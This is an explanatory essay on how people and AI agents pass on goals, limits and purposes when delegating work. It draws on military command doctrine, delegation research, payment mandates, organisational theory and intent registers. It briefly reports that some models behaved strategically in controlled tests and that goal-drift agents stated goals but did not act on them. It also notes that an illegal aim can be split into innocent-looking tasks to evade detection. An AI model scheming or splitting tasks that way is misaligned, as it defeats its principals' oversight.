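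| Hyper-critical help | Learns that line 3 will be shut for a month of repairs, and buys nothing | What the bearings are for, and what else the company cares about |

Only the last of these strictly needs the purpose. After the fire, an agent that knows the planner wants 500 bearings by Friday can find them elsewhere without asking why. But the purpose becomes useful when the agent can't get the whole result. If no supplier can deliver all 500 in time, the agent has to choose between 450 on Friday and 500 on Monday. If it knows that line 3 would stop at the weekend without a delivery, it can choose the 450 on Friday. An instruction such as "the date matters more than the quantity" would lead to the same choice, but the planner would have to think of that case beforehand.

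The agent could ask her. *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, a later paper on the theory, treats whether an agent may reopen the terms of its task as one dimension of its autonomy. Asking works well when the agent can tell that something is wrong, but an agent that knows only the part number and the supplier has no reason to ask whether line 3 will be running next month.

An agent that takes more initiative also causes more conflict, even if it means well. It may disrupt parts of the plan it hasn't seen, or be mistaken about what its alternative will achieve. The planner might have avoided the Friday supplier because its bearings wear out quickly on line 3. She may also object that changing suppliers was not the agent's decision. So an agent that knows the purpose of a request still needs to know how far it may depart from the request to achieve that purpose.

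### When officers' plans break down

Armed forces have long dealt with this problem, since subordinates often have to act when the plan has failed and they can't reach their commander. IDA, an American defence research institute, gives the example of Admiral Nelson at Trafalgar. Nelson told his captains that if they could not see or understand his signals, they would not go far wrong by placing their ships alongside an enemy's. The German army later made this a general practice called *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-oriented command, which relied on trust and on commanders knowing their subordinates well.

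The US Army added "commander's intent" to its doctrine in 1982. Its 1993 manual calls for a concise statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, which officers two levels down must understand. The statement should guide them even when the plan no longer applies. *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare*, an article from the Marine Corps Association, argues that the more likely commanders are to lose contact with their units, the more clearly they must state their intent. A software purchasing agent can nearly always message the planner, so it is more often limited by her attention than by lost contact.

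Real statements of intent often contain too much detail about method. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, ranging from 21 to 484 words. In one long statement, a brigade commander on exercise in California mostly told each unit where to move and what to attack. When a battalion commander later asked what his unit's mission was, the brigade commander told him he had to get one particular task right, or another task force would not get through. That answer would have been more useful in a crisis than the written statement because it explained why the task mattered.

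Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether subordinates understand a commander's stated intent. They worked with four active-duty US Army battalions, each with a battalion commander and four company commanders. Each battalion commander received a brigade order and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back.

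The researchers next wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its assigned mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted overall. In the other, the company had completed its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases, the statement of intent contained enough information to guide the decision. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, and later compared this with what the company commanders had decided.

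Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these, or 53%, matched their intent. Three of the 17 matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the situation. In three more, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's own, but he accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six leaves 11 of 32, or 34%. Officers who had served longer under their commander did not match his intent more often.

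The successful company commanders referred specifically to the statement of intent. The unsuccessful ones had it in writing but generally didn't refer to it, and it played no part in their decisions. Other failures had little to do with communication. One officer chose to move his company when there was no time to, and others put off acting until they had more information. Some disagreed with their commanders about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay".

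The study was small and had no comparison group working without statements of intent, so it can't show how much the statements helped. Better officers may both read their orders more carefully and make better decisions. The standard was one person's answer, and a different decision may have been just as good. But the results are strong evidence against assuming that a clear statement of purpose is enough, even between trained members of the same profession who have had two weeks to prepare.

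Battalions can use the same exercise as training. The commander and the subordinates each explain on video how they would respond to several situation reports, then watch the recordings together to find where their reasoning differs. The exercise would be much easier with a software agent. Before handing over the bearing order, the planner could ask the agent what it would do if the best supplier had only 450, and correct it if she disagreed. A good answer wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, since some of the trading agents in the goal-drift experiments stated their goal correctly and then failed to act on it.

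Giving people a purpose is also not enough to coordinate them. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave brigade commanders their objectives and considerable freedom. At one point, one brigade stood by while two others fought to capture an objective.

### Delegation between AI agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), applies ideas like these to AI agents that give work to other agents or to people. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating a task. These decisions also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set out roles and boundaries, make the intent clear, and establish trust between the parties. The paper proposes a framework but reports no trial of it, so its claims about what would work are untested.

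They list eleven features of a task that affect how to delegate it. Some, such as cost and duration, mostly affect which agent to choose and how closely to watch it. Others change what the principal has to hand over:

- If the outcome is easy to verify, a test can replace much of the explanation. Anyone can count 500 bearings.
- If success is a matter of preference, as with a logo, the principal has to convey those preferences, usually over several rounds of feedback.
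- If the task depends heavily on its context, the agent needs more background, and the principal has to reveal more private information.
- If the action is hard to undo, the agent needs tighter limits on its authority. Signing a contract is riskier to delegate than drafting one.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until somebody can verify the outcome of each part. This would reduce how much each agent has to understand, but the whole task can still fail even if every part passes its check. One agent could find an approved supplier, another could negotiate a price below 12,000 euros and a third could confirm that 500 bearings had arrived, without any of them noticing that the diameter was wrong for line 3. Tomašev and colleagues also note a related danger, that someone with an illegal aim can divide it into innocent-looking tasks, and an agent that sees only one of them is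 unlikely to detect the aim.

The principal-agent problem, which economists have studied at length, arises when the agent's motives differ from the principal's. The agent may put its own interests first or withhold information, and explaining the purpose won't necessarily help. Suppose the company uses an outside broker that earns a 2% commission on each order. The broker earns 18 euros more by recommending the 11,700-euro offer instead of the 10,800-euro one, even if it understands that the bearings are for line 3. If it also represents the supplier, telling it that the line will stop without them may even raise the price.

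According to Tomašev and colleagues, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although some models have behaved strategically in controlled tests. An agent may still pursue an objective that its designers specified badly. The problem will probably grow if agents hire each other in open markets, where each may work for a principal whose aims the others don't know.

A principal could respond by keeping every decision, but that has a drawback too. In *Contract complexity incentives and value delegation*, Mookherjee and Reichelstein consider an organisation whose contracts can cover only a limited number of contingencies (economists call such contracts incomplete). If the principal gives a manager authority to deal with the other agents, the principal loses some control, but decisions can reflect what the manager knows. In some circumstances the gain is larger than the loss. The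 purchasing agent is in a similar position to the manager when it hears about the fire before the planner does.

### Small losses in a long chain

Management researchers use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and system instructions give current AI agents a very wide zone, because the agents comply with anything that isn't clearly forbidden. In a long chain of such agents, a small misunderstanding of intent can spread because each agent passes it on.

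In the bearing order, the planner might tell the purchasing agent to get the bearings by Friday so that line 3 doesn't stop. The purchasing agent tells a sourcing agent that the bearings are due on Friday. The sourcing agent tells a quoting agent that the order is urgent, and the quoting agent tells a negotiating agent to insist on express shipping. The negotiating agent then pays for express shipping on an order that leaves the supplier the following Monday, even though nobody in the chain has broken a rule.

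A simple calculation shows how the losses could add up. Suppose each hand-off keeps the purpose intact with probability 0.9. The chance that it survives n hand-offs is:

$$
P_n = 0.9^n, \qquad P_4 = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66
$$

If each hand-off has a 0.9 probability of preserving the purpose, the purpose survives four hand-offs 66% of the time and ten hand-offs 35% of the time. The 0.9 is illustrative. The calculation assumes that success at one hand-off doesn't change the odds at the next, and that no agent recovers a purpose once it is lost.

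In practice, losses at different hand-offs may well be related. If every agent runs on the same model, they may all have trouble with the same few orders. In the extreme case, one order in ten would fail at the first hand-off and the rest would pass through all four, so 90% would survive. Vague wording could have the opposite effect, by making each further loss more likely.

A shared record of the planner's original statement would stop one agent's mistake from passing to the next, but it wouldn't make any agent more likely to understand what it reads. If every agent reads the statement and understands it with probability 0.9, the last agent has a 90% chance of knowing the purpose, however long the chain is. The chance that all four agents understand it is still only 66%, again assuming independence.

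Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an agent could challenge a request that is permitted but ambiguous, or ask a person to confirm it. Agents would have to do this sparingly, because people who are asked too often start approving requests without thinking. The chain could also include "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get fresh authority from the human principal. Accepting liability settles who is liable for a mistake, but the principal gets a chance to restate the purpose only if the agent stops.

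Limits are easier to preserve than purposes. Tomašev and colleagues describe access tokens that each agent in a chain can restrict further before passing them on. If the token also prevents agents from removing restrictions, a limit of 12,000 euros can reach the last agent intact even if no agent in the chain understands the reason for it.

Access credentials rarely record why access was granted. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu note that a credential may authorise a class of actions without recording the purposes or conditions of the original grant. A person who received one might notice the gap and ask about it. Bucci and Lu doubt that automated systems can use the same judgement, which makes stating the conditions more important.

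### Whether intent can be handed over

Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, argue that agents can delegate obligations to each other but not intent. They define intent as a goal, a plan and a readiness to commit to that plan, all of which are internal to one agent. An obligation can be represented by an explicit token, called a "burden", which passes from one agent to another and leaves a record of each transfer. Other tokens represent permissions and prohibitions.

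In a system that matches patients to clinical trials, for example, the duty to decide on enrolment can pass from one physician to another as shifts change, but neither a colleague nor a software agent can take over a physician's intent to keep the patient safe.

Milosevic and Rabhi also state the claim as a formula. If I(a) stands for the intent of agent a, it amounts to:

$$
I(a) \not\equiv I(b) \quad \text{for any agents } a \text{ and } b
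$$

This formula means only that no two agents' intents are identical. (It also needs to exclude the case where a and b are the same agent, or it implies that an agent's intent differs from itself.) Two copies of a contract are different sheets of paper, but sending someone a copy still gives them the terms. The formula therefore doesn't show that intent can't be transferred in any sense that matters to the planner.

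Milosevic and Rabhi use "intent" for something close to what Bratman calls an intention, and they are right about intentions. The planner's commitment doesn't move into the agent when she sends a message. The agent has to form its own intention, and it may fail to. But she can tell the agent the goal, the limits and the purpose, and the agent can store all of them. Software agents can be copied more fully. If a belief-desire-intention agent's entire store is loaded into an identical second agent, the second will pursue the same goal by the same plan with the same persistence, whether or not its intention counts as a new one.

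Falcone and Castelfranchi's notion of adoption describes the relationship better. An agent adopts a goal when it has that goal because another agent does, and only for as long as the other agent does. This explains why the purchasing agent should stop when the planner cancels the order, even though it could still get the bearings. To stop at the right time, it must know whose goal it is pursuing and learn when she gives it up. A record containing only "500 bearings by Friday" leaves out whose goal it is.

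The other half of the claim, that obligations can be transferred, also needs qualifying, because Milosevic and Rabhi themselves say that legal responsibility stays with the people or organisations the agents act for. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes a California law, AB 316, under which a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The company therefore keeps its own duties when it delegates the task of ordering bearings to an agent.

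The law also does not need an intention to pass from one mind to another. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts routinely infer intent from conduct or attribute it to a party for reasons of policy, and have never treated it as a simple report of someone's inner state. Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people or organisations behind it.

In practice, the non-transferability claim means that a record of an obligation doesn't prove that the agent has understood it. In the hospital example, any physician who takes over the decision already knows that patients should be safe. A quoting agent that receives a burden to "obtain three quotes" has no such background knowledge. The planner could include much of her intent in the obligation by writing the burden as "obtain quotes that will keep line 3 running".

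### What a signed mandate proves

A company may also need to prove to outsiders what it asked its agent to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, for this purpose in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among its principles. The earliest version, as PayPal describes it, had an "Intent Mandate" in which the user approved conditions, such as a budget, for an agent to act on later. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent may buy and a payment mandate for how it may pay.

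If the planner wants the agent to buy the bearings while she is away, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent tells her what it thinks she wants it to buy.
2. She approves the conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls without a language model. Her signature creates two "open" mandates, one with conditions on the goods and one with conditions on the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
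3. The agent finds a suitable offer, and the merchant sends it a signed description of the order. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that particular order.
4. The merchant's software checks the order against her conditions on the goods. The firm that supplies the payment details checks the conditions on payment.
5. The merchant and the payment processor return receipts.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show which conditions the planner approved, which order the agent accepted, and whether the order met the conditions. Nobody can alter them afterwards without detection. A company card with a limit of 12,000 euros would also block an order for 13,000, but it wouldn't prove what the planner had asked for. Since other parties' software reads the conditions and acts on them, a mandate works as an intent component for the planner's limits.

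The planner's signature on the mandate doesn't prove that the conditions match what she wanted. The shopping agent writes the contents of the mandate, and the specification leaves open how the agent works out the task. If the agent enters the wrong diameter and the planner doesn't notice, her signature makes the mistake look like her intent. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* includes this type of failure, in which an instruction is valid, authorised and correctly executed but still violates the person's intent.

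The purpose is also hard to put into a mandate that others can check. Developers can define new types of condition, but each needs a precise method for evaluating it. A merchant can check a price, a quantity or a part number, but not whether an order will keep line 3 running. The company may not want the merchant to know that the line is at risk. If the run on line 3 is cancelled on Thursday, an open mandate that lasts until Friday will still pass every check.

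Tomašev and colleagues consider AP2 useful for capping the losses from a failed task, but point out that it doesn't verify the quality of the work or provide a way to recover money. Version 0.2 also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the purchasing agent wanted a second agent to place the order, the company would have to devise its own way to pass on the authority, or ask the planner to sign again.

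## How an organisation's goals are written down and checked for conflict

A signed mandate records what one planner approved for one purchase. If a company wants its agents to serve the whole organisation's aims, it has to write those down too. This is hard because the people who run a company often want different things and may never have settled which should come first.

### One company, several aims

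In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), the economist Herbert Simon questioned whether an organisation has a goal in the ordinary sense. Most decisions have to satisfy several requirements, and Simon argued that it is often arbitrary to call one of them the goal and the others constraints. The purchasing agent could look for the cheapest 500 bearings that will arrive by Friday, which makes price the goal, or for the earliest delivery that costs at most 12,000 euros, which makes price a constraint. Simon thought it more accurate to treat the whole set of requirements as the goal. The wording still affects what an agent does. If its record names price as the goal, it will probably keep looking for savings after it has found an acceptable order.

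Goals also form chains. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* summarises Simon's theory, in which each goal is an end for the activities below it and a means to the goal above it. The company buys bearings to keep line 3 running, and runs line 3 to fill customers' orders. In the encyclopedia entry *Organizations* (Blau, Perrow and colleagues), the sociologist Charles Perrow points out that an observer can enter such a chain at any level. Whoever writes the agent's record also has to choose a level. "Keep line 3 running" is more useful to a purchasing agent than "make a profit", which leaves the agent to work out almost everything.

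Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) treats a company as a political coalition whose members have different goals. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, quotes their view that goals result from continuous bargaining and learning, a process that "will not necessarily produce consistent goals". At the factory, production may want plenty of spare bearings, while finance wants less money tied up in stock. Perrow adds that an organisation may attend to incompatible goals one at a time. The company might cut its stock of bearings in spring and rebuild it after a line stops in autumn, without deciding which goal matters more.

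An organisation's stated goals may also differ from the goals it pursues. Perrow contrasts official goals with "operative" goals, which show in the policies an organisation carries out. At one hospital he studied, the official goals changed only gradually, while the hospital's emphasis moved from poor Jewish patients to middle-class patients, Jewish and non-Jewish, and it did more research relative to teaching. An agent that followed the official goals would have had the wrong priorities by the standards of the people in charge.

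Organisations sometimes leave their goals vague on purpose. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), Eric Eisenberg argued that leaders can use ambiguous goals to unite people who disagree about the details. Production and finance can both support "reliable supply at reasonable cost", but an agent choosing between a Friday delivery for 10,800 euros and a Wednesday delivery for 11,700 has to favour one side. Writing a ranking into the agent's record reopens the dispute that the vague wording avoided, while leaving it out means the agent settles the dispute order by order, probably without anyone noticing.

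An intent component for a whole company shouldn't depend on a single consistent goal. It could store production's aims and finance's aims separately, record who owns each, and alert both owners when the aims conflict. But this could bring up all the company's conflicts at once, and a company used to handling them one at a time may not have the time or goodwill to do so.

### Roles and obligations that agents can read

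Simon thought that many of the requirements on people's decisions come from their roles and have little to do with their personal motives. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several software agents work together, have described organisations in a similar way, using files that software can read. One of the best-known formats is MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced in 2002. It has separate parts for structure, goals and obligations:

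- The structural part lists roles, groups and the links between them. For example, a planner may have authority over a buyer.
- The functional part breaks goals down into trees. "Bearings in stock" might divide into getting quotes, placing an order and receiving the goods, in that order. It also bundles goals into "missions" that one agent can commit to.
- The deontic part (from the Greek for duty) connects the other two. It specifies which missions each role permits or obliges an agent to take on.

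An agent that takes the buyer role can look up its mission and find that it must get quotes and place the order. It can also find that the warehouse agent is responsible for receiving the goods.

OperA, which Virginia Dignum presented in 2004, puts more emphasis on the agents' independence. The organisation defines roles, objectives and norms in advance. Each agent then takes on a role through a contract, which can include terms specific to that agent, and further contracts cover its dealings with other agents. The company can therefore describe what it expects of a buyer without knowing who will build the buying agent or how it will work.

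A designer could build the same obligations into each agent instead. That is simpler, and the agent doesn't have to interpret anything while it runs. But if the company reorganises and finance must now approve orders above 10,000 euros, someone has to find and change every agent that might place one. Agents that read the description can pick up the new rule from one place. They can also join an organisation that their designers had never heard of, or work out which agent to chase for a missing quote. These benefits depend on somebody keeping the description up to date, and on every agent understanding its terms the same way.

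Ordinary software could read the description for the agents, tell each one what it currently has to do and reject orders that lack approval. This works for simple agents, but they then can't use the description to plan ahead.

Filipe (2010), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes an agent that takes on a role by copying the role's beliefs, obligations and values into its own stores. The agent has duties whether or not it knows about them. When it does know about a duty, it may still decide not to fulfil it and accept the penalty, using a ranking of norms by importance. Filipe also points out that following norms saves an agent from long calculations about what would be best. This resembles Bratman's case for plans, except that here the organisation has already settled what the agent should do.

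A company would probably not want its purchasing agent to weigh whether breaking the vetting rule was worth the penalty. But the ranking is useful when duties conflict, as they may for an agent that both buys for production and looks after the stock budget.

### How a network keeps to a declared intent

Computer networks offer a more practical precedent. Network engineers traditionally configured devices one by one, which becomes unmanageable in a large network. Intent-based networking lets them declare the result they want and leaves software to work out the settings. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), also known as RFC 9315, defines the approach and uses "intent" to mean the goals and outcomes an operator declares without specifying how to achieve them.

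One example of intent is an instruction to keep a particular customer's traffic off one vendor's equipment, even if service suffers. "Deny traffic to this address range unless it comes from that one" is only a rule. A factory's reorder rule would not count as intent either, but "keep line 3 supplied" would.

For the customer's traffic, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares the outcome. The system asks about anything unclear and explains the trade-offs, so it may take several exchanges to reach a valid statement.
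2. The system stores the validated statement in what Clemm and colleagues call the "single source of truth".
3. It translates the statement into a course of action, such as a set of routes that avoid the vendor's equipment.
4. It applies the necessary settings to devices across the network.
5. It monitors where the traffic actually goes.
6. It compares this with the stored statement.
7. If the two differ, it corrects the settings or alerts the operator, who may decide to change the intent.

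The comparison in the sixth step continues for as long as the intent is in force. Clemm and colleagues want it to catch "intent drift", in which a network that originally met the intent gradually stops doing so. Suppose a cable fails and the network automatically sends the customer's traffic through the vendor's equipment. Every device might still have the settings the system gave it, so a program would have to check the traffic against the declared outcome, not just check the settings, to detect the problem.

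The stored statement is an intent component because the software uses it both to choose settings and to assess the results. It also helps with conflicts. Clemm and colleagues note that when two ordinary rules clash, a person or an outside program has to resolve the conflict, because the rules don't show what they were meant to achieve. An intent-based system should explain the consequences of conflicting intents so that the operator can choose between them.

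Clemm and colleagues report that many vendors already sell products of this kind, but their document defines concepts and does not test any product. They also warn of "intent-washing", or giving older technology a fashionable new name. Networks are also a favourable case because software can measure which equipment a packet of data passes through, while the meaning of "reasonable cost" depends on what production and finance last agreed.

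Their definition of intent also leaves out the reason for it. The operator may be avoiding the vendor because of a security flaw or a contract dispute, and the system can follow the intent without being told which. The phrase "even if service suffers" ranks avoiding the vendor above service quality, which settles one foreseeable conflict. But if the vendor fixes the flaw, the network will keep avoiding its equipment until somebody remembers to withdraw the intent.

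### Enterprise designs and the evidence for them

Several designs from 2026 would give companies a similar layer for their language-model agents. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose the most detailed record. They define an intent as:

$$
I = \{G, C, A, \Pi, X, S, T\}
$$

The bearing order would fill the seven parts like this:

| Part | Entry for the bearing order |
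|---|---|
| G, goal | 500 bearings in the warehouse |
| C, constraints | At most 12,000 euros |
| A, authority | The planner's authority to buy parts for line 3 |
| Π, policies | Vetted suppliers only |
| X, context | Current stock, open quotes and the production schedule |
| S, success criteria | Right quantity and diameter, confirmed on delivery |
| T, temporal requirements | By Friday |

Nobody can alter the original record. If an agent reinterprets the request or changes its plan, the system stores a new version alongside the old one. A negotiating agent four hand-offs away could check the planner's own request rather than rely on another agent's paraphrase. The system also records ambiguity, which can prompt a question or a human review.

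The format has no separate field for purpose. A company could include the purpose in the goal or the context, but nothing in the format would prompt it to. Sharma and Shah's own example is a request for a summary of a customer incident, with a deadline and a required confidence level, but it doesn't include what the summary is for. They present the whole design as a proposal and assess it only by argument.

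deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, does include the purpose. The design has an "Intent and Outcome Layer" that captures the business purpose of each request, the expected outcome and who is asking. deVadoss reports results for 10,000 business tasks. The full design achieved "safe success" in 70.6% of them, compared with 45.2% for a single agent with a broad prompt. Safe success means completing the task without breaking a policy or corrupting the agent's memory.

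These figures look like experimental results, but deVadoss appears to have calculated them from a formula without running any agents. In condensed form, the probability that a design succeeds at a task is:

$$
P(\text{success}) = \sigma\Big(\beta + \rho - \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k x_k\Big)
$$

The function σ turns the total into a probability. The five x's are the task's complexity, risk, ambiguity, hand-offs and dependencies, and each w is the weight deVadoss gives one of them. The terms β and ρ depend on the design, and ρ raises the score for features such as contracts and verification. A design with more of these features will therefore score higher largely because the assumption that they help is built into the formula. deVadoss also recalculated the results with six parts of the design removed one at a time. The intent layer wasn't one of them, so even if the results are accepted, they don't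 measure its contribution.

*Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) uses the term "intent engineering" for building a company's goals, priorities and trade-offs into the systems its agents run on. Its main example is Klarna, a payments company whose customer-service agent handled two-thirds of enquiries and saved about $60 million. In May 2025, the chief executive admitted that the company had cut costs too far and that service had suffered. Vishnyakova concludes that the agent lacked a formal statement of how to balance savings against customer loyalty.

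That explanation is possible, but Vishnyakova gives no evidence of what instructions the agent had. The chief executive's admission suggests another, that Klarna's managers put savings first and the agent did what they wanted. If so, a formal record would have contained the same mistake. It might have made the priority easier to notice and question, which would be a benefit, though not the one Vishnyakova claims.

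In Vishnyakova's other large example, employees of the telecoms company TELUS configured more than 21,000 AI assistants of their own. She asks what stops these assistants from working to contradictory priorities, and finds no public answer. The lack of an answer doesn't show that the assistants conflict. Many of them may draft emails or summarise documents, and so have little opportunity to interfere with each other.

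Newer proposals have not yet supplied the missing evidence. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, October 2026) presents a seven-layer model for large companies, in which agents may propose actions but need explicit authorisation to carry them out. Goujon, an architect at IBM, labels the performance figures as targets and reports no measurements. However, the book states ten hypotheses and what would refute them, so other researchers could test the model.

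### A furnace batch and a power limit

Markaj and colleagues went a step further and built a small working system. In *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026), they start from three ways in which automated factories lose track of what people wanted:

- **Lost intent.** Engineers turn a goal into machine settings and then discard the reason for it. The settings still work, but no part of the system can explain what they are for.
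- **Silent conflict.** Two agents receive incompatible goals, and neither knows about the other's. The clash comes to light only when a machine shuts down or misses a target.
- **Stale intent.** An agent keeps pursuing a goal after circumstances have changed, for example after a customer has cancelled the order.

Markaj and colleagues argue that people currently prevent many conflicts between goals. Engineers reconcile goals when they design a plant, and operators notice when something looks wrong. As agents take over, the company loses this informal protection. They propose replacing it with a shared store where agents register what they intend to do before they do it. Each entry contains a goal, a general strategy, requirements and the context in which the intention is valid.

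The test has two agents. A production scheduler plans to run a high-temperature batch from 14:00 to 16:00, which will draw about 92% of the plant's peak load. An energy manager aims to keep total load below 80% of the peak from 13:00 to 17:00. Each agent states its intention in an English sentence.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, converts both sentences into structured entries, using only terms from a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary Python code does the rest. When the second agent registers, the code compares its entry with the one already in the store. For these two entries, the test amounts to:

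$$
\max(14, 13) < \min(16, 17) \quad \text{and} \quad 92 > 80
$$

The first condition holds because the two periods overlap between 14:00 and 16:00. The second holds because the batch needs more power than the limit allows. The system therefore reports a serious conflict, with the limit exceeded by 12 percentage points. It explains the problem in plain language and suggests either starting the batch at 17:00 or reducing its power. It can only advise, so one of the agents or a person has to accept the change.

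Markaj and colleagues then simulated the plant's load. Without the check, the batch exceeded the limit for two hours. With the check and the later start, the load stayed below 80% throughout. This shows that the parts work together and can catch a conflict before it does any harm, although Markaj and colleagues describe their plant model as deliberately simple.

The test used one scenario and two sentences, too few to measure how often the system would miss a conflict or raise a false alarm. Both sentences gave exact percentages and times, which made the language model's task easy. If it had misread 92% as 29%, the code would have approved the batch. Markaj and colleagues plan to have an operator confirm each entry, which would help but would also use some of the time automation is supposed to save.

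The scenario covers only silent conflict. The store would preserve a goal that engineers might otherwise discard, but nobody in the test needs to look up a goal. Entries can also be changed or retired. This is necessary for dealing with stale intent, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will update an entry when a customer cancels.

### What an ordinary scheduler would catch

Factories have long used scheduling software that checks whether planned jobs exceed a shared resource. If job i needs an amount d of power between its start time s and its end time e, and C(t) is the limit at time t, the standard condition is:

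$$
\sum_{i:\ s_i \le t < e_i} d_i \le C(t) \quad \text{for every time } t
$$

At 14:00 the batch needs 92% of peak load and the limit is 80%, so a scheduler given both figures would have rejected the plan, even without the reasons for the batch or the limit. It would also catch a harder case that the proof of concept doesn't include, where two batches each need 45% of peak load. Each is within the limit, but together they exceed it by 10 points.

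Markaj and colleagues compare their system with having no check, not with a scheduler. In their scenario, detecting the conflict depends on a resource, two periods and two numbers, and the stated goals seem to add nothing. Their best reply is that a scheduler needs both figures, and the energy manager's limit may be in a separate system that the scheduler never reads. That is a good argument for a shared register of plans and limits, but it doesn't show that the register needs to include goals.

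They also argue that rule-based software detects only the conflicts its designers anticipated, and that a language model with a formal vocabulary could do better. In the proof of concept, however, the model only translates the sentences. The Python code checks for a kind of conflict that its designers anticipated, as a scheduler would.

Goals could matter more for resolving the conflict. If the 80% limit exists to avoid a high electricity tariff, the company might pay the tariff to get an urgent batch out on time. If it protects an overheating transformer, the batch has to wait. The scheduler can't tell from the number 80 alone which case applies. The prototype didn't use this difference, since both of its suggestions changed the batch and left the limit alone.

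Other conflicts don't involve a shared resource. Suppose the purchasing agent orders bearings for line 3 while another agent arranges to close line 3 permanently at the end of the month. The order is within budget, and the closure doesn't need the warehouse or the loading dock, so a scheduler would accept both plans. To detect the conflict, a program needs information that the bearings are for line 3.

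An organisation can tell an agent what a purchase is for without building a general intent layer. Many production planning systems already link each purchase order to the production order that needs the parts, a practice called "pegging". When someone cancels the production order, the system can flag the purchase as unnecessary. That link is a small intent component, since it records the purchase's purpose.

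Pegging works because planners express demand for parts in quantities and dates. It would not reveal that the planner asked for 500 bearings when 350 would do, because the production order contains whatever quantity she entered. Finance could catch some of the excess with a ceiling on stock, which is again an ordinary rule. A more general layer would have to catch conflicts that nobody had recorded as a link or a number. Markaj and colleagues have not tested a layer on such a case, and the enterprise proposals include no such test either.

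## How agents in a team rely on each other's intentions

A shared register can reveal that two agents' plans clash, but agents that depend on each other also need to know when a plan they were relying on has failed. Suppose the purchasing agent expects the 500 bearings on Friday, and a scheduling agent has booked a crew to run line 3 on Saturday. On Friday morning the supplier cancels, and no other supplier can deliver in time. The purchasing agent drops its intention, as Cohen and Levesque's rule for individual commitment allows once a goal has become impossible. It doesn't tell the scheduling agent, because the rule doesn't require it to, and the crew arrives on Saturday to find the line stopped.

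### Why two intentions do not make a convoy

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses two drivers to illustrate the problem. Driver A leads the way to B's home, and B follows until he recognises the route. Each intends to do his part and knows that the other does too.

This arrangement fails easily. If A realises that he doesn't know the way, he has to give up the goal of leading B there, and nothing in his intention stops him from speeding off. If B recognises the route, he has what he wanted and may pull over to enjoy the view. Even considerate drivers can misread each other. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead him, and make other plans. When B stops with car trouble, A may assume that B knows the way from there and drive on.

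Levesque and colleagues' remedy is the joint persistent goal, which extends the individual persistent goal to a group. For two agents x and y, a condition p and a reason q for pursuing it, the definition is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(\text{JPG}\ x\ y\ p\ q) \equiv\ & (\text{MB}\ x\ y\ \neg p)\ \wedge\ (\text{MG}\ x\ y\ p) \\
& \wedge\ \text{UNTIL}\ [(\text{MB}\ x\ y\ p) \vee (\text{MB}\ x\ y\ \Box\neg p) \vee (\text{MB}\ x\ y\ \neg q)]\ \ (\text{WMG}\ x\ y\ p)
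\end{aligned}
$$

MB stands for mutual belief, which means that both agents believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. MG, the mutual goal, means that they mutually believe that both want p to become true. WMG means that they mutually believe that each has at least a weak goal, which Levesque and colleagues define for x as:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(\text{WG}\ x\ y\ p) \equiv\ & [\neg(\text{BEL}\ x\ p) \wedge (\text{GOAL}\ x\ \Diamond p)] \\
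& \vee\ [(\text{BEL}\ x\ p) \wedge (\text{GOAL}\ x\ \Diamond(\text{MB}\ x\ y\ p))] \\
& \vee\ [(\text{BEL}\ x\ \Box\neg p) \wedge (\text{GOAL}\ x\ \Diamond(\text{MB}\ x\ y\ \Box\neg p))]
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent has a weak goal to achieve p if it is still pursuing p, or if it believes that p is already true or impossible and wants the other agent to know. The two agents start out mutually believing that p is false and that both want it to be true. Each can count on the other to have this weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for it has gone.

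With the weak goal, each agent can rely on the other either to keep working or to report back. A simpler definition would have both agents keep the ordinary goal until they mutually believe that it is finished. Neither could be relied on to do that, because an agent can't go on pursuing something it has privately found to be impossible.

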